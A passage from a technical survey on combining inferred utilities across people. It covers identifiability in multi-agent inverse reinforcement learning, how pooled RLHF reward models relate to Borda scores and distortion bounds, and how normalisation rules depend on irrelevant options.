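In other replies, John Broome and Mathias Risse used the formal theory of measurement to try to determine the sizes of utility gaps directly from preferences. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that they had identified a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had overlooked, but still found their proposal inadequate as a normative argument.

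Caradonna and Raines offer a different reason to use lottery utilities. They call people's utilities comparable if some common change to the outcome always raises everyone's utility by the same amount, so that the change can serve as a common unit. They prove that, for sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, essentially only lottery utilities and their suitably normalised logarithms can have such a unit. This leaves a planner who wants a common unit little choice in the shape of the utility functions. But more than one unit can qualify, and sums in different units will generally rank the options differently.

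## Agents observed in games: effects on others that behaviour does not show

If the planner knows how each person ranks the joint plans, its only problem is the n − 1 unknown weights. But when agents affect one another, the planner may not be able to learn those rankings from their behaviour. Ann's choices show how her own actions change her reward, but not how Bob's actions change it, unless she can influence what he does.

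A *game* gives each player a payoff for every combination of actions. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player is Boltzmann-rational, with some inverse temperature β, given the other players' policies.

### Two neighbours and their music

Ann and Bob are now neighbours, and each decides every evening whether to keep quiet or play loud music. If both keep quiet, each gets 3. If both play, each gets 1. If only one plays, that person gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because playing is better for each of them whatever the other does, yet both prefer two quiet homes to two noisy ones.

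Now suppose that they actually enjoy each other's music, so that each gets 5 more whenever the other plays.

| Outcome | Original payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Altered payoffs (Ann, Bob) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both quiet | 3, 3 | 6 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Only Bob plays | 0, 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Only Ann plays | 5, 0 | 5 | 5, 5 | 10 |
| Both play | 1, 1 | 2 | 6, 6 | 12 |

Under the original payoffs, Ann gains 5 − 3 = 2 by playing when Bob is quiet and 1 − 0 = 1 by playing when he plays. Her gains are the same under the altered payoffs, at 5 − 3 = 2 and 6 − 5 = 1. Her best response is therefore the same in both games, and so are the choice probabilities of a player who sometimes makes mistakes. With β = 1 for both neighbours, each plays on about 77% of evenings in either game. An observer could not learn whether they enjoy the noise next door or put up with it, however long they listened. But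 the outcome with the highest total payoff changes from both quiet to both playing.

Rescaling the two players' payoffs does not help. Under the original payoffs, both neighbours prefer two quiet homes to two noisy ones, so no positive weights give both playing the highest weighted sum. Under the altered payoffs, all positive weights do, because 6 is the highest payoff for each neighbour. The planner can't even rule out joint plans that are not Pareto-optimal, which it could do without weights when the data gave each person's ranking of those plans.

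In general, player i's payoff uᵢ can change to

uᵢ′(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + hᵢ(a₋ᵢ),

where aᵢ is the player's own action, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's, and hᵢ is any function. When player i compares two actions, hᵢ cancels. With five players and four actions each, hᵢ consists of 4⁴ = 256 numbers for every player, compared with four unknown weights for the whole group. By choosing these functions, we can give any combination of actions the highest sum without changing anyone's behaviour.

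A planner can learn more by asking the agents to compare whole outcomes. Again with β = 1, Ann picks "both quiet" over "both playing" 88% of the time under the original payoffs and 5% under the altered ones. As before, such comparisons leave only the scales undetermined.

Repeated play can also help if the players react to each other. Suppose Bob starts quiet and then copies whatever Ann did the evening before, and Ann discounts at 0.9. Under the original payoffs, staying quiet forever is worth 30 to her, and playing forever is worth 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Under the altered payoffs, playing forever is worth 5 + 9 × 6 = 59. Her behaviour now shows what she thinks of Bob's music, because she can influence how much of it she hears. It would not show this if Bob played every evening regardless of what she did.

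### The non-strategic part of a game

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, called the hidden part the nonstrategic component and made it part of a general theory. They draw a game as a network in which each point is a combination of the players' actions. A line joins two points if they differ in one player's action, and the number on the line is that player's gain from switching. These numbers determine all the equilibria, but the payoffs cannot be fully recovered from them.

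The paper writes every game as the sum of three games. The *nonstrategic component* contains the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions. In the *potential component*, whenever one player switches actions, a single function of the outcome changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. This function is called a potential, but it is unrelated to the one in potential shaping. The *harmonic component* contains cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where at least one player always has a reason to switch.

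A player's nonstrategic component is their average payoff over their own actions, with the other players' actions held fixed. Under the original payoffs, Ann's average is 4 when Bob is quiet and 0.5 when he plays. Under the altered payoffs, the averages are 4 and 5.5. Subtracting these averages leaves the same game in both cases. When Bob is quiet, Ann gets −1 for keeping quiet and 1 for playing. When he plays, she gets −0.5 for keeping quiet and 0.5 for playing.

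Candogan and colleagues proved that changing the nonstrategic component can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the neighbours' game, the only equilibrium is the one outcome that is not Pareto-optimal under the original payoffs, but it becomes the only Pareto-optimal outcome under the altered payoffs. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) likewise notes that games with the same gains from switching have the same equilibria, but that the efficiency of those equilibria may differ between games.

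Setting the unknown component to zero can lead to bad advice. After the subtraction, the two people's payoffs sum to −2 if both stay quiet, 0.5 if one plays and 1 if both play. A planner who relies on these sums would recommend that both play, but that outcome has the lowest total if the original payoffs are the true ones.

### What an observed equilibrium reveals

The hidden function hᵢ is not the only problem for a learner that infers rewards from play. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) starts with the *stag hunt*, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are Nash equilibria.

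Suppose an observer only ever sees both hunting stag. This shows that neither hunter would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag, and leaves all other payoffs free. Freihaut and Ramponi give two payoff tables that fit:

- Both get 2 for stag and −1 for hare, and 0 if they choose differently. Stag is now best whatever the other hunter does, so the hare equilibrium has disappeared.
- Both get 2 for stag and −10 for hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 2 and the stag hunter gets −1. Now the hunters can also settle into an equilibrium where they choose differently.

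Agents trained on such a reward may learn strategies that are not an equilibrium of the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi proved that, in games with many steps, some player could then gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is the largest possible return up to a constant factor. Requiring the inferred reward to preserve every equilibrium of the true game would help, but finding even one equilibrium is computationally intractable in general.

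Another response is to estimate the whole set of payoffs consistent with observed play. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* and prove how fast any method can estimate that set. For the neighbours, the set would contain both payoff tables, so a planner could see that the best total is undetermined.

### Averages over the opponent's actions

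As with a single agent, mistakes make behaviour more informative. Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt with hunters whose inverse temperatures are 0.5 and 1, and who hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time. Assume the observer knows the inverse temperatures and knows that both hunters have the same payoff table. Let x be the gain from choosing stag when the other hunts stag, and y the gain from choosing hare when the other hunts hare. The log odds of each hunter's choices, divided by that hunter's β, give

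0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.53 and 0.78x − 0.22y ≈ 2.09,

so x is about 3 and y about 1. This rules out both of the misleading tables.

However, it does not determine the sum of the hunters' rewards. If each hunter gets 5 more whenever the other hunts hare, x and y stay the same. The total for two stag hunters is still 6, but the total for two hare hunters rises from 2 to 12.

Without the assumption of a shared payoff table, even the gains are uncertain. For a one-step game, Freihaut and Ramponi's general formula reduces to

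Σ_b ν(b)·R(a, b) = λ log μ(a) + V,

where μ(a) is the probability that the player takes action a, ν(b) is the probability that the opponent takes action b, λ is 1/β, and V is an unknown constant. The left side is the reward for a, averaged over what the opponent does. Behaviour in one equilibrium reveals only this average, and only up to V.

When Bob plays on 77% of evenings, Ann's choices show that playing gains her 0.23 × 2 + 0.77 × 1 = 1.23 on average. The same choices would also fit a gain of 1.23 whether or not Bob plays, or a gain of 5.4 when he is quiet and none when he plays. The problem grows with the size of the game. With 10 states and 5 actions per player, each player's reward has 250 entries, but that player's policy has only 40 independent numbers.

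Observing Ann when Bob plays at a different rate removes this ambiguity. If he plays on only 20% of evenings, her average gain from her own action is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. Together, the two averages give her separate gains of 2 when he doesn't play and 1 when he does. But the extra 5 she may get from his music cancels when her actions are compared, however often he plays. Observing Ann with new opponents can therefore reveal how her gain from her own action depends on Bob's, but not whether she is better off when he plays.

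In games with several states, a new opponent also changes the transitions between states, much as a new environment does for a single agent. Freihaut and Ramponi show that observing an agent against two opponents can identify its average reward up to a constant, if the rank condition that Rolland and colleagues found for single agents holds. The theorem requires the average reward to be the same against both opponents, which is guaranteed only if the opponent's actions do not affect the reward.

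### When the other player's choices fill the gap

Under some assumptions about the game, an observer can learn Ann's reward from Bob's behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi consider *linearly separable* rewards, which are the sum of one term for each player's action, in *zero-sum* games, where one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Bob's choices reveal how his actions change his own reward. If switching actions raises his reward by 2, it must lower Ann's by 2. The two players' behaviour together then determines the reward up to an additive constant.

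Assuming that the game is zero-sum restores identification, but this is no use to a planner adding the two rewards, because they sum to zero at every outcome and so all outcomes tie. The assumption also fixes the exchange rate between the players in advance, at one unit lost by Ann for each unit gained by Bob.

Separability alone does not make effects on others identifiable from behaviour. Suppose that keeping quiet lowers a neighbour's own reward by 1 and raises the other neighbour's by k, whatever the other one does. Both will usually play music, and an observer who knows β can infer the loss of 1 from how often they keep quiet instead. Their total reward is highest when both keep quiet if k is more than 1, and when both play if k is less than 1. But the observer cannot infer k from any amount of such behaviour, because k does not affect either neighbour's decision.

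### Choosing which interactions to observe

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader infers the follower's reward from these responses, then chooses the policy that should work best against a follower with that reward. The leader only needs to infer the reward well enough that this policy earns it nearly as much as it would earn if it knew the true reward. The paper calls this kind of identification *strategic identifiability*.

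Even this can fail with unlimited data if the leader never varies its policy. In a simple case of the paper's proof, each player chooses action 1 or action 2. One type of follower gets 0.75 for matching the leader's action and 0.25 for not matching, and another type has these payoffs reversed. The leader gets a payoff of 1 whenever the follower chooses action 1. If the leader always mixes its two actions equally, both types expect 0.5 from either action and choose action 1 half the time, so the leader can't tell them apart.

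But the leader needs opposite policies for the two types. With β = 4, a leader who always chooses 1 gets the matching follower to choose 1 about 88% of the time, and the other type only 12% of the time. Bergerault and colleagues proved that for any single policy the leader observes, some pair of followers looks identical under it, and no method can guarantee a small loss against both with a probability above one half.

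Their algorithm addresses this by experimenting. It repeatedly chooses the policy whose response should carry the most Fisher information about the follower's reward, then refits the reward to all the responses so far. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the follower's β is known. After K rounds, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many observations reduce this bound roughly tenfold. The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with β and with the bound on the feature weights. In the worst case, no algorithm can guarantee an average loss below R√(d/K)/44, where R is the leader's largest possible reward, so the dependence on K cannot be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

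One test of the algorithm used a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, built from records of elephant movements. Rangers chose among 23 patrol schedules, and poachers chose among 23 locations. Over 50 runs, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from rangers who already played an optimal or equilibrium policy. Its advantage was clearest when the rangers' priorities changed after learning. Another test used a synthetic game where only one of the leader's actions revealed anything about the follower. The algorithm learned quickly, while leaders with randomly chosen policies fell further behind as the number of actions grew.

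All these results measure success by the leader's own payoff. The rangers need to predict where poachers will go, so effects that never influence that choice cannot hurt the rangers, but those effects can still matter to anyone who adds up both sides' rewards. The simulation describes the poachers' reward with three features: how well the patrol covers a location, how valuable the location is, and the product of the two. If some patrol schedules also frightened poachers equally wherever they went, describing their welfare would require a feature for that fear. Observers could not learn the feature's weight from the poachers' choices under any patrol, because the fear would cancel whenever a poacher compared two locations. The leader's d/√K guarantee therefore does not extend to the sum of both sides' rewards, however large K becomes.

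### Methods that report recovered rewards

Several methods nevertheless return a reward function for each agent. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) split a problem with N agents into N single-agent problems. This makes inference efficient, but they observed that rewards learned naively this way tend to lack insightful structure.

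Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that the rewards their method recovers are highly correlated with the true ones in a mix of cooperative and competitive tasks. Fitting the behaviour alone cannot guarantee this. Ann's original and altered payoffs predict exactly the same choices, yet their correlation across the four outcomes is −0.33. The high correlations must therefore depend partly on the tasks, where agents may influence one another over many steps, or on how the method chooses among rewards that fit the behaviour. Correlation also ignores scale, so even a perfect correlation for every agent would not determine the weights in the sum. Yu and colleagues set every agent's rationality parameter to 1, which amounts to the equal-noise convention.

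Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when someone uses inferred rewards to help another agent. They assume that agent i, in a group of n, maximises

rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' r),

where r is an agent's *intrinsic* reward and λᵢ is its altruism, which can be negative. (This λ has nothing to do with the entropy weight.) Within one group, an agent's spite is easily mistaken for its taste. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each agent in two groups that behave differently enough identifies its altruism exactly and its intrinsic reward up to a constant.

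In one experiment, three slightly antisocial chefs worked in a simulated kitchen, two per shift. The learner inferred their intrinsic rewards, and an artificial partner then used these to help or hinder a chef to any chosen degree. The error was the difference between the chef's return with this partner and with one that knew the true rewards, scaled so that random guessing scores 1. It was 0.025 when the learner had data from all three pairs, and 0.330 when it had the same amount of data from one pair. An earlier method, which also used data from one pair, scored 0.450. With that method, making the partner more altruistic did not make the chef better off, and sometimes made the chef worse off.

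The success depends on the model's assumptions. One is that an agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, so Ann could not get 5 directly from Bob's decision to play. Villin and Dimitrakakis reply that such effects can be written into the state. The effects then show in Ann's behaviour only if she can influence that part of the state, as she could when Bob copied her. The model also assumes that all agents have the same β and that each agent cares equally about everyone else. Both assumptions link the agents' reward scales, so the common unit comes from the model rather than from the observed behaviour.

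## One reward model fitted to many people

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit one Bradley–Terry reward to comparisons pooled from many annotators and train a language model to write answers that score highly. If the annotators want different things, the fitted reward is a compromise between them, which we can work out exactly under ideal conditions.

### Pooled rewards and the Borda score

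Halpern and colleagues consider a single prompt, a fixed pool of candidate answers, unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Let D(z) be the probability of drawing answer z from the pool, and P(y over z) the share of choices in which people pick y over z. Both answers in a pair come from the pool at random, so training minimises

−Σ_y Σ_z D(y)·D(z)·P(y over z)·log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

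At the minimum, changing the score of any one answer slightly makes no difference. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

Σ_z D(z)·P(y over z) = Σ_z D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is the *Borda score* of y, the chance that a random person prefers y to a random answer from the pool. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the 18th century. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

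Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable against most alternatives, so they depend on which alternatives are in the pool. Suppose people pick x over y 55% of the time, x over z 60% of the time and y over z 68% of the time. If the pool contains each answer once, and an answer compared with itself counts as 50%, x scores 0.550 and y scores 0.543. If we add a paraphrase of z that people judge exactly as they judge z, x scores 0.563 and y scores 0.578. Now y ranks above x, although nobody has changed their mind about either. The Borda rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is why Arrow's theorem does not force it to have a dictator. The average utilities of x and y would stay the same, because adding a copy of z does not affect what anyone gains from them.

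Actual training departs from the ideal conditions in ways that can make the compromise worse. Many developers replace annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The reward then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, and a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. Real reward models also compute scores from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward linear in such features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This can happen because the same few parameters must also fit all the other comparisons.

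### Why win rates are not average utility

Suppose there are only two answers and every user has β = 5. Of these users, 70% prefer y by 0.3 and 30% prefer x by 1. On average, x is better by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09. But the share of comparisons that x wins is

0.3·σ(5) + 0.7·σ(−1.5) = 0.298 + 0.128 ≈ 43%,

so the pooled reward puts y ahead.

The discrepancy arises because σ is curved. The minority's utility gap is more than three times the majority's, but the minority picks its preferred answer only 99% of the time, compared with 82% for the majority. If choice probabilities were linear in the utility gap, x would win more than half of the comparisons exactly when its average utility was higher. With any other relationship, two populations can produce the same pooled choices but differ in which answer has the higher average utility.

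The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if utilities have no upper limit. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with β = 1, where 70% of users prefer x by 1 and 30% prefer y by M. x wins 51% of comparisons even if M is a million.

When we fitted Carol's and Dan's choices separately and added the scores, Dan's influence grew without limit as he became more consistent. Fitting one model to their pooled choices limits that influence. Suppose each user's utility is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and the feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues proved that the pooled weights are then proportional to an average of the users' own weights. Each user counts in that average in proportion to the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of picking the first answer. This factor is 0.25 for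 a user who chooses at random and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure. As a user's preferences get stronger, the factor shrinks at the same rate as the preferences grow, so the formula implies that the user's contribution levels off at a fixed size. The paper concludes instead that the most confident users drop out entirely.

### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad the result can get, assuming that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users make Bradley–Terry choices with the same β. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half of the best achievable average.

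If each user makes only one comparison, some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose β = 5 and there are many answers, one of which is special. A minority of 19.9% of users value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80.1% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons against any other, so the data are fair coin tosses and any answer could be the special one. A method can only guess which one it is, and with many answers it will almost certainly guess wrong. The answer it picks then has an average utility of 0.080 instead of 0.199, about 2.5 times less.

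As the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero and the number of answers grows, the ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

This is 2.53 for β = 5 and close to β/2 for larger β. For β = 1 it is only 1.08, because σ is nearly linear over small gaps. With unlimited users, noisier choices therefore reveal more about average utility. When each user makes several comparisons, the same lower bound holds for any method that rarely picks an answer that loses to every other answer. RLHF is such a method when there is no limit on how far the model may change.

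*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound exactly. Instead of fitting a reward, it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy, which is possible if the policy can mix several answers. The proof places a straight-line limit on the curve. For utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(β[u(x) − u(y)]) − ½ ≤ β[L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)],

where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β is its average slope between 0 and β. Let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaged over users, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. So the highest average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's, and L/ℓ is the same expression as the lower bound.

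| Method | Distortion with no limit on the policy | Distortion when the policy must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The last column describes normal practice, since developers penalise a tuned model for moving far from the model they started with. RLHF can then fail badly. Suppose β = 10 and there are three kinds of answer, a, b and c. A small group, 0.045% of users, values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. All other users value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, but the starting model almost never writes c, so the tuned model must in effect choose between a and b. The average utility of a is about 220 times that of b. But b beats c in 0.050% of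 comparisons, because of its few supporters, and a beats c in only 0.035%, so the pooled reward puts b above a. The majority's mild preference for a over b barely shows in the comparisons, because the majority picks c over either one almost every time.

Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of RLHF has no limit at any β if the selection of one answer for a pair can depend on the other answer. They point out that Chatbot Arena uses the same pooled fit for its leaderboard and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

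These are worst cases. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick an answer they value at 0 over one they value at 1 about 1% of the time. At that rate, β ≈ 4.6, and Nash learning's distortion is at most 2.34.

### Asking the same person again

The coin-toss argument relies on each user making a single comparison. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study what happens when the same user compares the same two language models on the same task several times. They aim to rank the models by average utility over users and tasks.

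Let p be the probability that a given user picks model x over model y on a given task. The average utility gap is the average of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), divided by β. If each user compares the models once per task, we can estimate only the average of p. With two comparisons per task, we can also estimate the average of p², which is how often x wins both, and with d comparisons we can estimate the averages of all powers up to p^d. Two populations can have the same values for all these averages and still have average utility gaps of opposite sign, because the log odds are not a polynomial in p. However, the error in approximating the log odds with a polynomial of degree d shrinks exponentially in d. Aiyer and Shao proved that if the average utilities of any two models differ by at least Δ, then on the order of log(1/Δ) comparisons per user on each task are necessary and, with enough users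 and tasks, sufficient.

A natural algorithm estimates each user's utility gap by maximum likelihood, restricts each estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages the results. For a user whose true gap is 1, noise can only lower the estimate. The average is therefore too low by order 1/√d, and adding users doesn't reduce this error, so the algorithm needs on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions.

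One correction removes the restriction and replaces the estimated log odds, log(W/(d − W)) for W wins out of d, with

H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

A user who picks x four times out of four then gets a value of 2.08 instead of infinity. On average, this formula gives the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series for the log odds, so its bias disappears quickly as d grows. Another algorithm keeps the restricted estimates but adjusts each one to correct its bias.

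The fourth algorithm, named after Russian roulette, stops at random. It estimates the k-th term of the same series from whether one model won all of the first k comparisons, and gives later terms more weight because it reaches them less often. Its maximum number of repetitions is also of order log(1/Δ), but the average stays constant. In simulations with gaps between 0.06 and 0.002, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per user and task.

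Aiyer and Shao also built a population from 140,000 Arena votes. They sorted the prompts into 30 groups, fitted Bradley–Terry scores within each group, and used the scores of five language models as the true utilities. They then shifted the mix of tasks to make the problem as hard as possible for the simple algorithm without changing any model's average utility. The simple algorithm needed many more repetitions, while the other three algorithms were barely affected. The users were simulated, so the experiment tests the algorithms but not whether real people behave as the model assumes.

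The number of repetitions also depends strongly on β, which the logarithm hides. For Δ = 0.1, the bias bound in the proof for the roulette algorithm requires a maximum of 12 repetitions when β = 1, but about 380 when β = 5. By comparison, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes in an Arena dataset from January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user across all their prompts.

Repeating a question also helps only if each answer is independent of the others. People who remember their last answer will probably repeat it. If the randomness comes from fixed personal biases, which is one of the two standard interpretations of the Bradley–Terry model, asking the same person again adds no information.

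### The assumption that puts users on one scale

Both papers assume that all users have the same β and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. The shared β puts users' utilities on a common scale. The range alone would not, because a user's utilities don't have to fill it, as they do under normalisation methods that stretch everyone's utilities to the same range. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) also uses a single β in its distortion bounds for voting rules. It assumes that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

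If users differ in β, even unlimited repetition can produce the wrong ranking. Repeated comparisons recover each user's log odds, and averaging these weights each user's utility by that user's β. In the earlier example, the 70% who prefer y have log odds of 1.5 and the 30% who prefer x have log odds of 5. Dividing both by a shared β of 5 gives utility gaps of 0.3 and 1, so x is better by 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.09 on average. But if the minority's β is 10, their gap is only 0.5. Their choices would be the same, but y would be better by 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06. If β is unknown but the same for everyone, it doesn't affect the ranking, because it scales every gap by the same factor.

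The guarantee for Nash learning still holds in a weaker form when β varies between users, from β_min to β_max. User i then chooses like someone with β_max whose utilities are multiplied by βᵢ/β_max. These scaled utilities still lie between 0 and 1, so the distortion bound for β_max applies to their average. For the true utilities, the bound can grow by a factor of up to β_max/β_min. In the experiment with tilted bars, consistency varied by a factor of six between participants. With a β_max of 4.6, that much variation would raise the bound from 2.34 to about 14.

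The range from 0 to 1 limits how much anyone can have at stake. If utilities could run from 0 to M, the lower bound would rise to about βM/2. The range also sets a zero point, which affects the ratio of average utilities but not how answers rank by average utility. Adding 1 to all utilities in the coin-toss example changes no choices, but the two averages become 1.199 and 1.080, and their ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.11.

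### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting how users may differ. They assume that users' utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, so for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. If x and y have the same average utility, each then wins half of the comparisons. Raising the average utility of x pushes its win rate above 50%, so the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility.

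Their *sign estimator* uses this by choosing the reward function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how far apart it scores the two answers. The usual training loss also depends on the size of the gaps, so it can give the wrong ranking even under symmetry. In one of the paper's examples, answers have two features, and two equally common types of user give them weights of (2, −1) and (0, 1). The average is (1, 0). The first type has stronger preferences and counts for less in the pooled fit, which points about 13° away from the average. With unlimited data, the sign estimator recovers the direction (1, 0) exactly.

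The symmetry condition fails in the example with 70% and 30% of users, and the sign estimator also ranks y higher in that example. The Gaussian models that economists often use to describe varied tastes satisfy the condition.

To test the sign estimator on preferences that were not designed to be symmetric, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people. They gave GPT-4o-mini the survey answers of real individuals and asked how likely each person would be to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. From these probabilities they fitted a utility function for each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. The angle between the learned and true averages was 63° with standard training and 41° with the sign estimator, and the share of pairs ranked differently was 12% and 8%. When they increased the variance of preferences between people twelvefold, that share was 18%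 with standard training and 11% with the sign estimator.

This method also needs a common scale. Aouad and colleagues give every user's choices the same amount of noise (β = 1) and fix the utility of one reference option at zero. The zero point cancels in every comparison, but the noise level does not. If GPT-4o-mini gave more extreme probabilities for one simulated person than for another, that person's utilities were larger and counted for more in the "true" average. Suppose the first type in the two-type example actually has β = 2. Its weights are then (1, −0.5), and the true average is (0.5, 0.25). The choices are the same as before, so the sign estimator still returns (1, 0), which is now 27° from the true average.

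### Teachers who share one reward

An older approach treats disagreement as error. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, consider many demonstrators, each of whom acts optimally for a reward with feature weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is the same for everyone and ηᵢ is random noise. They compare this with John Rawls's idea that people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly. The goal is a policy that does well under w*, so the question of how to trade one teacher's interests against another's never arises.

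The assumption that all the teachers' weights scatter around w* in the same way also implies that they are similar in scale. The demonstrations do not show this, because a teacher's optimal behaviour would be the same if their weights were ten times as large.

Even so, the demonstrations may not reveal the best policy. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a task with three actions, each of which is best for exactly a third of the teachers, although one is better than the others under w*. A different w* would make another action the best but split the teachers the same way, so even infinitely many teachers could not show which action is right. In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than copying a randomly chosen teacher. Two standard IRL algorithms do nearly as well as this when applied to the pooled demonstrations, and copying a random teacher is itself close to optimal if the noise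 is small.

Pooled reward models do something similar when people really do want different things. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that everyone gets the same expected utility as if, for each question, the model picked a random annotator and followed that person's choice. The proof assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it picks each answer with the probability its fitted reward implies. In the earlier example, the model would choose x 43% of the time. As annotators become more consistent, strength of preference stops mattering, and a majority with a weak preference can impose any amount of harm on a minority with a strong one.

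Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this extreme pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Following the preferences of a randomly chosen person lost only a limited part of the highest achievable total utility. But they measured that total by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant and adding the resulting utilities, so each person's weight depended on how consistently they chose. In the kidney and food data, participants differed mainly in the size of their fitted preferences, which a Bradley–Terry fit cannot separate from choice noise.

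## Calibrating by normalising each reward

One way to handle the missing common unit without collecting more data is to discard the size of each person's inferred utilities. *Normalisation* divides each person's utilities by a statistic of those utilities, such as the gap between the best and worst options, and then adds the results.

Let mᵢ be the average of person i's utility uᵢ over the n available options.

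| Rule | Person i's rescaled utility | What becomes equal for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Range | (uᵢ − min uᵢ)/(max uᵢ − min uᵢ) | The gap between the best and worst options |
| Variance | (uᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ, where σᵢ² = (1/n)·Σₓ(uᵢ(x) − mᵢ)² | The spread around the average |
| Unit sum | (uᵢ − min uᵢ)/Σₓ(uᵢ(x) − min uᵢ) | The total above the worst option |
| Best minus average | (uᵢ − mᵢ)/(max uᵢ − mᵢ) | The gain from the best option over a random pick |

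Multiplying uᵢ by a positive number or adding a constant changes none of these results, so the sums are the same whether Bob's utilities are 0, 0.5 and 1 or 0, 1.5 and 3. The range rule leaves Ann's utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 unchanged because they already run from 0 to 1. The sums are 1, 1.1 and 1, as before, and B wins. Under the variance rule, Ann's utilities become 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30 and Bob's become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sums are −0.09, 0.16 and −0.07, so B wins again.

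### An option that nobody wants

Adding an option D, worth −4 to Ann and 0.2 to Bob, changes the choice even though both of them prefer B to D. Ann's utilities now span 5 units instead of 1, so the range rule divides the differences between her other utilities by 5. Her rescaled utilities for A, B, C and D are 1, 0.92, 0.8 and 0, while Bob's are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.2. The sums are 1, 1.42, 1.8 and 0.2, so the choice moves from B to C, Ann's least favourite of the original three options.

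The other rules have the same weakness. The table shows the weight each rule puts on Bob's original utilities when Ann's have a weight of 1. As before, B wins when this weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, and C wins when it is above 1.2.

| Rule | Bob's weight with A, B and C | Bob's weight with D added |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 1.01 | 5.3 |
| Unit sum | 1.07 | 8 |
| Best minus average | 0.93 | 2.8 |

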